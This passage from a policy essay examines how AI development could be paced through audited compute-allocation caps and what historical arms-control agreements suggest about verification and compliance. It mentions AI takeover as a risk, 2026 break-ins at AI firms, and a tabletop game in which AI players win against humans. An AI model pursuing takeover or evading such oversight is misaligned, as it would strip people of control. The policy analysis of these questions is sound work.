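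Checking companies inside one country is easier, because a government can order its own companies to open their records. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could impose a pause on its developers with almost no preparation, for instance by making them use all their compute to serve customers. Finding qualified inspectors may take longer. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that California passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028.

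Stan also gives one of the few actual prices for this kind of work. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI use, and OpenAI paid for them. Routine inspection of several companies would presumably need funding from outside those companies.

### The Larsen–Dean scheme

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a system of verified records showing how companies use their compute, which companies could start building now. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argued that nearly every plan for pacing AI development needs such records. Even a rule about safeguards fails if a company can switch them off on machines that nobody is watching. Auditors therefore have to check that the compute they can see is being used as the company claims, and that the company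 has no hidden compute.

A week later, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how to do this:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job its chips run, measured in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Each entry says who started the job, on what type of chip, and with what model or data. If an AI agent launched the job, the log points back to that agent.
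2. **Classification.** Staff convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. People and AI systems then sort the jobs. Any job that improves capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also helps safety. The company estimates separately how much compute was idle.
3. **Publication.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that it classed as non-capability research, picked at random so that bigger projects are more likely to appear.
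4. **Audit.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample is useful. If a tenth of the compute in that category were going to capability research, 30 draws would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

Larsen and Dean want false reports to carry legal risk. Companies would first include the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later submit them in financial disclosures or under a stricter law. Executives who might be liable for a false report would have good reason to check it themselves.

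The second half of the proposal moves compute away from capability research. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with a sample company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100%. The remainder appears to be work for customers that the company also uses as training data, which counts towards the capability total.

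Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They use the term for a very rapid burst of progress caused by recursive self-improvement. They call the estimate rough. They also think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use that time to put a more lasting agreement in place.

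Any such estimate has to assume how much research slows when it loses compute, and how soon the explosion would otherwise come. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that gives a way to check the first assumption:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company cuts research compute from 64% of its total to 15% and its labour stays the same, progress slows to about 52% of its former speed. At that speed, the cap delays the explosion by a year if the explosion was otherwise about 13 months away when the cap began. But AI agents now do much of the labour, and the compute they use also counts towards the cap. If labour fell in the same proportion as research compute, progress would slow to 23% of its former speed, and the cap would cause a year's delay even if the explosion had been less than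 four months away. The estimate of a year's delay is therefore plausible for an explosion due in 2027 or early 2028, but it depends heavily on that date, which nobody knows.

A cap on the share of compute used for capability research also weakens as a company grows. Once the company has 4.3 times as much compute, 15% of the total allows as much capability research as 64% did before. Anyone who wants a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the absolute amount.

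*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) compares a cap on compute for AI R&D with a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research. Lifland and Dean slightly prefer the cap, but think combining the two would be best if politics allowed it. The cap works immediately, whereas the older-models rule has more effect over the long run.

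In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) questions whether safety research has to take its compute from capability research. In Gan's model, a company can take it from customers instead, mostly early on. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, doing so reduces the chance to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. The result depends on early safety research being very productive, which is far from certain. In Larsen and Dean's example, by contrast, most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers.

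### Safety work or capability work?

A company under a cap has a strong incentive to label its work as research the cap doesn't cover. The label will often be debatable, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, start from the simplest definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capability work. Nobody could game that definition, but it would leave no room for safety research or for serving the public. They therefore exclude some narrow kinds of work and count doubtful cases as capability research. Some real safety projects would lose compute under this rule, but that seems reasonable if the alternative is a cap that companies can evade by argument.

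Lifland and colleagues avoid the question by having auditors check only that a company publishes the code and results from its safety share. A company will not want to include its best capability ideas in that work if its competitors can read them. But anything useful it publishes will also reach developers outside the agreement.

IFP, a think tank, would delay the cut until it is clearly necessary. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. A company would have to move resources to safety or to wider use of existing AI only after it passed a threshold. This would avoid slowing development too early, but auditors would have to measure capabilities and risks as well as compute.

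People who say they support "pacing" may mean any of these very different policies. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what the word means in practice, and expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

### Better algorithms and cheap ideas

A limit on compute gets looser as algorithms improve. Barnett (2025) distinguishes between making AI more capable by using more compute and by using compute more efficiently. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous model to a third every year, a project that now requires 100,000 chips would require about 10,000 in two years. That is about the smallest project that satellites can reliably find. An agreement could keep lowering its limit, but it would have to cover more and more small data centres.

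Capping research compute is meant to slow progress in algorithms as well. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a cap over taxes on AI use, bans on new data centres or six-month pauses in training. Researchers can think of ideas without many chips, but they need chips to test them. There is some evidence that research compute affects the pace of progress. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's AI research to AI itself, but Tadepalli puts the figure below 50% after allowing for the growth in research compute.

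Delaying only the big training runs would not limit the experiments. Lifland warns that unused improvements would then build up into a "software overhang", which could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed. Rivals could steal those improvements in the meantime.

These checks don't cover important discoveries that need hardly any compute. Westover and Sheffield treat small computing jobs as negligible, and Baker and colleagues leave them out of their inspection plan, partly because checking them would mean intruding on ordinary users' machines. This is sensible as long as progress depends on large experiments, but counting chips would no longer be much use if that changed.

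### Trade secrets

Checking an AI company's work could expose its models, its methods and its customers' data. Pfizer faced a similar problem when Russian inspectors visited in the 1990s, but the secrets at risk in an AI inspection would be the ones a rival most wants to steal.

Baker and colleagues suggest doing the analysis on small computers that both sides have physically secured, so that sensitive data need not leave the site. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a company could use one to prove that an approved model produced an answer while keeping the model secret. Covers on warheads under New START similarly let inspectors count the warheads without seeing sensitive details.

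Larsen and Dean's scheme needs less technology for protecting secrets, because the auditor works inside the company and the public sees little more than percentages and project descriptions. Some companies now allow embedded evaluators, who could do this work. But the logs leave out customers' conversations if the company has agreed not to keep them, so someone has to classify the compute used for those conversations without reading them.

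Baker and colleagues also worry that inspectors could abuse their powers. Equipment that can stop a forbidden training run could let whoever controls it stop a lawful one, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve stopping any run.

### If the agreement breaks down

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that pausing software progress while building ever more chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the pause broke down. Larsen and Dean's cap has a milder version of this problem, because companies keep the chips they move to other work.

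Frequent reporting limits how far a company can get ahead by breaking the cap. If companies reported every two weeks, rivals would learn of a large shift in compute within about two weeks, plus the time the audit took. By Tadepalli's formula, a company that raised the share of its compute used for research from 15% back to 64%, with labour unchanged, would do nearly four weeks' worth of research at the capped rate in two weeks. Its rivals could tolerate a lead of that size, unless AI began to improve itself during those two weeks.

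## When restraint held, and where AI differs

| Limit on | How rivals checked | Who broke away | How rivals answered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922–36 | naval attachés, letters | Japan, with two years' notice | raised their own size limit within eight months of the *Yamato*'s keel-laying | few new battleships for 14 years; competition moved to cruisers |
| All nuclear tests, 1958–61 | own sensors | Soviet Union, with a day's notice | underground after 14 days; in the atmosphere after 236 | collapsed after almost three years |
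| Nuclear tests except underground, since 1963 | own sensors | no proven case among members | – | held; testing moved underground |
| Germ weapons, since 1972 | nothing agreed | Soviet Union, in secret | not in kind; discovery took over 14 years | the United States held back, the Soviet Union did not |
| Missile launchers and defences, from 1972 | satellites | Soviet Union, with one radar; later the United States, with six months' notice | complaints about the radar; Russia dropped START II a day after the American exit | limit on defences lasted 30 years; warheads multiplied |
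| Medium-range missiles on land, 1987–2019 | inspectors, satellites | Russia, by the American account | United States withdrew | both sides destroyed their existing missiles; the treaty ended |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, since 1991 | nothing agreed | nobody openly | – | about 25,000 weapons cut |
| Long-range warheads, 2011–26 | inspectors, data, satellites | Russia, by ending inspections | United States withheld its own data within four months | expired with no announced build-up |
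| All nuclear tests, since the early 1990s | worldwide sensors | France; four countries outside the halt also tested | Pakistan followed India after 17 days; nobody else followed | no announced test since 2017 |
| Training of frontier AI models, 2026 | company statements, some evaluators | each company ended its own pause | no known response | pauses of days or weeks |

Whether a limit lasted depended less on inspections than on whether outsiders could see the forbidden thing for themselves. Battleships, explosions in the air and missile silos were all hard to hide, unlike germ weapons. The 1963 test ban has survived for more than 60 years without inspections, and the unverified pledges of 1991 removed more weapons than any treaty. New START had thorough inspections, but Russia stopped them.

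Rivals also matched each other's escalation less often than one might expect. The United States did not resume making germ weapons when it learned of the Soviet programme, and it did not test a nuclear weapon when China did in 1993. Both times it thought it was safe enough without matching its rival.

### Showing enough without showing too much

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. Rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money if they all cut back, but they rarely agree to. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this cannot be the whole answer, because a state that wants to prove its good faith can let its rival inspect it. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

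Their model has two states. In each round, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes some costly action, such as attacking B or building up its own forces. B can spend an amount c on secret arming, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability τ. B will keep an agreement without inspectors if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

As before, δ is the weight a party gives the next round. S is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict, and G is how much better off B would be once armed. The left-hand side is the reward B could lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right-hand side is what B can expect to gain.

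If B fails this test, it can admit inspectors and so raise τ. But A must not learn so much that it would rather break the agreement and attack, which gives a second condition:

1 + δW + R ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W is what A could expect from a conflict after seeing everything the inspectors saw, and R is what B could expect from expelling the inspectors and arming. The 1 is the value of the current round, since A cannot attack until the next. If the left-hand side exceeds the value of everything in dispute, no division will satisfy both states.

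Suppose, using invented numbers to illustrate how the two conditions interact, that δ is 0.95, so everything in dispute is worth 20. A conflict today would leave A with 10 and B with 5. B would have 17 once armed, and each attempt to arm costs 0.2. Then S is 5 and G is 12.

| Chance that one round of arming succeeds | Chance of detection needed without inspectors | Highest W that an agreement with inspectors can survive |
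|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 14.0 |
| 20% | 30% | 12.8 |
| 30% | 54% | 11.6 |

When B can arm faster, A needs to see more, but B can't safely show as much. Beyond some speed, no level of openness satisfies both.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always find an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. A would see any cheating almost at once, so the agreement would leave it no worse off. The proof assumes that a single round of arming achieves only a little. If one hidden advance could decide the contest, as in the repeated game with a decisive win, even a perfect inspector might detect it too late.

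In their saddest example, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but UN inspectors could confirm this only by entering Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioning the office that had hidden the weapons work. That office also protected Saddam, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams, so Iraq obstructed the visits. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was still hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

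Between the wars, British ministers similarly feared inspections, which France wanted for any limit on armies and air forces. They worried that inspectors would discover Britain's military weakness, the "bareness of the cupboard," and that France would stop believing Britain could protect it. No limits on armies or air forces followed, but the naval powers could agree to limit battleships because that needed no inspectors.

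Better-designed inspections can check compliance while revealing fewer secrets. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised they could not accept such inspections either. For the 1987 treaty they devised a narrower scheme, with a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

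Most of the limits that rivals could check from outside fit the theory. The end of New START may fit it too, since Putin complained that the West was helping Ukraine attack the same kind of bases that American inspectors were entitled to visit, though his complaint may have been a pretext.

Coe and Vaynman's theory fits the 1991 pledges less well. Nobody could check them from outside and nobody sent inspectors, but both governments wanted to get rid of most of the weapons anyway, and the theory sets aside states with no wish to arm. It also explains little about 1961, when the Soviet Union announced its tests instead of hiding them. The theory would predict no agreement on germ weapons, but governments signed one, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale.

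### Five conditions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) looked at attempts to restrain weapons from the medieval crossbow to the cluster bomb. They conclude that states want restraint when a weapon has little military value, or when its perceived horror outweighs that value. They count threats to stability and the prospect of a costly arms race as part of that horror. States can achieve restraint when the line between allowed and forbidden is clear, when each side can see whether the others are complying, and when few countries have to agree.

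A weapon's military value matters most to whether restraint holds. A church council banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, but they worked so well that they were in widespread use within decades. Clear rules also help. Governments have kept to a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which still lets armies dazzle an enemy temporarily, but rules that allowed bombers to attack some targets and not others broke down in wartime. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make almost no difference. According to Scharre and Lamberth, states hold back because they fear the enemy will reply in kind.

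Battleships fit these conditions well. They were very expensive and easy to count, and only five countries had to agree. Atmospheric nuclear tests fit too, particularly because the laboratories could keep testing underground. The countries that stopped all testing in the early 1990s had mostly learned what they needed, so they gave up little.

Germ weapons are a harder case. Scharre and Lamberth list them among the bans that have largely succeeded, and they credit a clear definition. That is fair if success means that armies have not used germs in battle, but the ban also forbids making germ weapons, which the Soviet Union did for years. The definition isn't very clear either, since whether work is banned depends on the laboratory's intentions.

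The five conditions also explain how agreements start better than they explain how agreements end. In 1934 battleships were as easy to count as in 1922, and the parties were the same five countries, but Japan left because it no longer accepted the ratio. Scharre and Lamberth do say that the desire for restraint changes over time, but that makes this desire hard to predict from the weapon alone.

Domestic politics may matter as much. Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. That would fit the 1991 case. War on the Rocks also notes that rivals have managed arms control in tense times as well as calm ones.

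NIPP (2026), an American think tank, offers a more pessimistic explanation. It argues that Washington is "loath to call out and seriously act upon" its opponents' violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps honouring agreements after the other side has stopped. The long dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar partly supports this, but Kennedy's quick return to nuclear testing in 1961 does not.

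The evidence is too limited to treat any of these explanations as a law. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only ten rows. It also covers famous cases and omits hundreds of weapons that nobody tried to limit, so it can't show how often the same conditions led to no agreement. The reasoning may also be circular, because historians often judge how much a government valued a weapon by whether it gave the weapon up.

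### What nuclear inspectors missed

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how often nuclear inspection systems had failed to detect a serious violation. The strongest systems had no known major failures, but that record is less impressive because very few states are known to have tried to cheat on them.

Weaker inspection systems did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally focused on sites that governments declared, and under those rules it missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, and the shock persuaded governments to let inspectors look for undeclared sites too. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the IAEA's original rules.

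Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI training need not be harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already solved. Engineers would have to find affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. Governments would have to set up an incomplete system early and expand it when they had the political will, since every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The argument applies only to training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and it assumes there is time to start small, as there was for nuclear inspectors.

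### Companies and their profits

Governments built or paid for the battleships and warheads they agreed to limit, but private companies are building frontier AI. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. An agreement has to restrain both, and if a government wants to stop, its own companies may lobby against stopping.

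In some ways private ownership makes inspection easier. Nuclear inspectors already visit many privately owned power plants. Baker recounts that other countries feared inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection. The IAEA has said that nobody has ever substantiated a leak of the confidential information it collects. Coe and Vaynman would expect civilian sites to hold fewer military secrets than army bases. AI laboratories are an exception because they hold valuable trade secrets.

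Researchers disagree about how many companies and countries would have to comply with an AI agreement. Scharre and Lamberth thought in 2022 that AI was so widely available that many would have to. Scher and colleagues assume the opposite in their draft treaty, which starts with only the United States and China on its governing council so that the council can act quickly. Each view is reasonable for a different target, because very few developers can train a frontier model, while almost anyone can use AI in a weapon.

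Profit makes restraint harder, largely regardless of who owns the laboratory. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to curb costly military competition but don't want to limit valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Coe and Vaynman give an example from the 1920s and 1930s. The great powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but none of them would have accepted such a ban.

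Banning all AI would be a similar mistake. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. But governments of that era did ban a few industrial products, such as exploding bullets. A limit on training more capable models is closer to those bans, because companies could still sell the models they have. It would still cost a great deal, because investors have paid for the next model as well as the current one.

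### Software that copies and improves

A developer that deletes a model cannot prove that it kept no copy, whereas a navy could prove that it had given up a battleship by sinking it. Scharre and Lamberth also point out that a country could load forbidden software as soon as inspectors left, far faster than it could build missiles. They suggest limiting something physical that is hard to change. For AI, the obvious candidate is chips. Cold War treaties took this approach by banning whole classes of missiles, because nobody could tell from outside which ones carried nuclear warheads.

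Copying does help a country that wants to pause in one respect, because its rival slows down as there is less left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. At the start, 81% of its progress comes from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up in this model, instead of six.

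Fast progress makes the pause harder to maintain. In Gan's model, a country that secretly resumes work has to be stopped before it catches up, and the time available to stop it shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement, because compute keeps doubling every six months. After two years, each side has 16 times as much compute and, with diminishing returns, four times the research capacity. A cheating follower could then catch up in less than six months. The other side would have to monitor it much more closely, and at some point the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefits of the agreement.

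With Gan's illustrative numbers, the agreement can hold for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both sides verifiably continue safety research during the pause, it can last about 25 months. *Plan A* calls for five years. Gan's estimate depends on guesses about what each government gains and what monitoring costs, so the 19-month figure is not a sound basis for planning. But it seems right that an agreement that let compute grow freely would need better monitoring every year just to stay as safe. Limiting the growth of compute would make monitoring needs rise more slowly, at a further cost to the companies.

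Battleships gave their owners no such problem. During the ten-year halt, shipyards did not become 16 times as productive every two years.

### Nothing to see or hear

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and uranium centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can detect some distance away. Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI, but one advantage he sees is that advanced chips come from far fewer suppliers than uranium does.

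Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry about what governments will do when they cannot tell who is ahead. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same evidence and both expect to win a war, or one could strike early because it feared the other was about to gain a decisive lead.

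Uncertainty can also be an argument for developing AI faster. In RAND's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps treats the main danger as the long, ambiguous run-up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the best humans. On this view, rivals who reached AGI sooner would have a clearer idea of where they stood. That may be true, but they would also have had less time to make their systems safe, and the first clear sign of their position might be an event that nobody could reverse.

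### A danger to the winner

The strongest reason for optimism is that advanced AI may threaten whoever builds it. A country that built more warheads did not expect them to turn on it. Rendall and colleagues count loss of control as a third risk of racing, alongside the old risks of being overtaken and starting a war. Root (2026) adds accumulating risks of this kind to a series of game models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

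Restraint depends on whether governments believe the danger is real. Scharre and Lamberth note that states did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until someone had used them. Governments negotiated nuclear inspections after Hiroshima, and Baker wrote in 2023 that some of AI's risks were still speculative by comparison. The break-ins of 2026 have made the danger more concrete, and companies paused afterwards, but nobody died and the pauses were short.

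A leader can also believe in the danger and race anyway, if he thinks his own engineers are careful and the other side's are not. Shared danger leads rivals to cooperate only if each thinks its own program is at risk. Even then, they have to want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that experts on nuclear weapons devote much of their attention to verification, but that it matters only once both sides are open to an agreement in principle.

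### Is it an arms race at all?

Some researchers object to the comparison. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) denied that a race to AGI was under way, although they accepted that politicians and companies increasingly talked as if one were. In October 2026, they and Rendall wrote that China still did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American efforts to win a race could start one, which would be the kind of security dilemma Jervis described.

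*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use the idea of a race with China to resist regulation at home. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. The paper argues that the same idea also reduces international efforts to unenforceable statements of principle.

These are good reasons to be careful with the word "race", but the leading American companies plainly do compete with one another. The case for a race between the two *governments* is weaker. The US government talks about winning and restricts chip exports, while China's published plans focus on getting AI into wide use. A restraint agreement should be easier to reach if one side is not yet trying to win, provided that side is not hiding its effort.

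### Playing it out

People have also used role-play to try to learn about AI rivalry. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI developers. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The players chose the export ban themselves, but the higher risk of war was the moderator's judgement.

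In one play of another tabletop exercise, developed by the AI Futures Project, the American government was unusually worried about AI and unusually competent. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In a second play, China's government had those qualities instead, while the companies and other players behaved much as one would expect in real life. China turned out to have much less leverage than the United States, and the AIs won easily.

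Two sessions are too few to measure anything, and the AI player's goals varied by chance, so luck may explain part of the difference. But the result fits the distribution of power in late 2026, when the companies closest to the frontier are American and only the American government can order them to stop.
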